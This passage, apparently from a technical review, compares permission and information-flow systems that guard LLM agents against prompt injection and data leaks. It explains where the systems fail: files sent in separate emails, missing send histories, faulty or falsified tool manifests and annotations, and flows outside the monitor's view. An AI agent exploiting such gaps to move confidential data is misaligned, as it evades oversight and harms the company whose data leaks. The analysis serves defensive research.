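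| A trusted checker accepts an unknown prover's theorem | Allow | Keeps the prover's limits | Has no rule for this | Untrusted until endorsed |

The invoice example shows most clearly what ChainCaps adds. Under ChainCaps, the signing tool can put the company's signature on the stranger's invoice, but the signed document still has no permission to trigger payments. The Compositor wouldn't catch a signing tool that added this permission, because its policies cover how sensitive data is, not who influenced it.

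All three systems fail on the salary list and the staff directory, and no choice of budgets or labels would fix this. Suppose the consultant may receive either file. The permission to send to the consultant is then in both budgets:

send to consultant ∈ B(list) ∩ B(directory)

An intersection contains a permission exactly when every intersected set does, so checking the combined budget gives the same answer as checking each file separately. Girrens and Wang note the same equivalence for the labels in SPA, where a check on a call's combined inputs passes exactly when each input would pass alone. These rules carry restrictions from one value to the next, but they can't create a restriction that none of the values had. The agent could also send the two files in separate emails, and then no value would combine them.

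The Compositor checks the whole set of tools, but here the agent uses the same tools for both files, so the platform would still need a record of what it has sent the consultant. APPA supports conditions on a session's history, so a company could forbid sending the directory after the salary list, or the salary list after the directory. The Fides paper says its system could also check a session's history. Someone still has to list in advance the dangerous combinations, which Spera calls minimal unsafe sets.

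The history also has to be accurate. APPA records an effect only when a tool reports success. If the consultant's mail server accepted the salary list but the confirmation never arrived, the agent could still send the directory.

### What blocked work costs

Schneider and colleagues defend strict rules by arguing that somebody will notice blocked legitimate work and can correct the policy, but a company can't recall data once it has left. This is a good argument for blocking by default when an agent tries to send salary data outside the company. It is weaker when a rule blocks most combinations of tools, because people then have a reason to loosen policies until the work gets through. Schneider and colleagues expect tool developers to prefer the most permissive policy that lets their tool run, and acknowledge that the Compositor can't distinguish a necessary block from one caused by a crude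 policy.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much policies like those in Fides reduce task completion. These policies lower the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the studies behind that figure compared a protected agent that received no approvals with an unprotected one that didn't need any. Real products often ask the user before any action with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks if it has to ask only when a call breaks a policy. By this measure, a basic label system reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

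The Prudentia agent is given the labels and policies so it can plan around them, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with Fides. Part of the reduction comes from grouping approvals. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But approvals were counted as if users accept every flagged call in a task that succeeds, so the results don't show whether users would reject a dangerous call. Endorsing a malicious email once would also approve all ten jobs.

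APPA tries to keep blocked calls from stopping a task by offering the agent another way to continue. The agent may be able to complete a missing step, get approval for that one call, or read untrusted material in a separate branch whose label doesn't affect the main session. On 20 office tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs with APPA, 35% without the suggested remedies, and 56.5% without the branches. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the extra blocking didn't measurably improve safety. The tasks favour APPA, since many of them test the kinds of recovery it provides.

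### Manifests and the flows that nobody sees

Each guarantee depends on someone having described the tools correctly. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, calculated what this means for a large collection. Suppose the manifest for each confidential source has an 8% chance of wrongly letting data out. A test that tries to steal from every source would report that ChainCaps blocks 92% of attacks, however many sources there are. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *S* sources is open is

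1 − (1 − 0.08)^S

With 60 confidential sources, which Karunanithi takes as typical of 200 tools, the chance of any opening is more than 99%. Keeping it to 5% would require an error rate of no more than about 0.09% per manifest. The simulated collections gave the same result when run through the real ChainCaps software and through APPA's.

Real errors tend to come from the same authors, which changes the figures. Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests, and a model that was too permissive about one source was often too permissive about others. With errors grouped this way, about 35% of the 200-tool collections would have an opening, and those collections would each expose about 14 sources on average, compared with five if the errors were independent.

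Karunanithi then used 114 real tools from four MCP servers, with rules written by APPA's developers as the standard. The models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the 15 models left at least one route open. Six still did when given the organisation's policy. Three recent Claude models made one such error in 279 decisions with the policy, and that error opened a route. To steal anything through an open route, an attacker would still have to find it and get an agent to use it. With correct manifests, ChainCaps blocked every attack in the simulations.

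These models wrote manifests from the servers' own descriptions of their tools, so a false description will lead to a false manifest, even though better models may soon make very few mistakes of their own. Shi and colleagues found that about one tool in ten has a description that doesn't match its code, and a hostile developer can write whatever description suits the attack.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose et al., 2026) compares descriptions with behaviour instead. It looks for tools in an agent's code, prompts the agent to use each one, and rewrites the descriptions from what it observes. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. This shows that it can list tools accurately, which is easier than finding hidden effects. A tool that behaves well during these trials would get a harmless description. By default, AgenTRIM also labels tools that only read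 or retrieve as low-risk, and `summarize` could easily be mistaken for one.

How a system treats unlabelled tools also matters. Fides, which Microsoft added to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May, treats their output as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgot to label the payroll reader, the agent could post salaries anywhere. APPA treats such output as unknown and blocks it at any sink whose policy depends on the missing label, unless an approved procedure can supply the label. This is safer, but somebody has to label the tools before the agent can do much.

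Labelling every tool by hand is slow. In Microsoft's test system, each tool on a new server needs a description of its output, a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and a policy. Microsoft suggests using MCP annotations as a shortcut, so that a tool marked as read-only and closed to outside entities could always run. Since a hostile developer can falsify both annotations, the shortcut is safe only for servers the company already has reason to trust.

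Even accurate manifests would leave out flows the monitor can't observe. ChainCaps doesn't monitor what happens inside a shell or on a remote server. Kolluri and colleagues assume every tool's code is trustworthy, and the original Fides paper assumes the same of tool descriptions. Both assumptions are reasonable for `read_file` and `send_email`, which the company wrote, but hard to justify for `summarize`.

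Platform operators want a rule for chains partly because they can't tell what a tool like `summarize` does, yet each of these systems needs someone to specify that. An operator can still assume the worst and write a manifest stating that `summarize` sends its input to strangers and returns untrusted text. ChainCaps would then block the tool from receiving the salaries, and the user would need a summariser that the company has checked.
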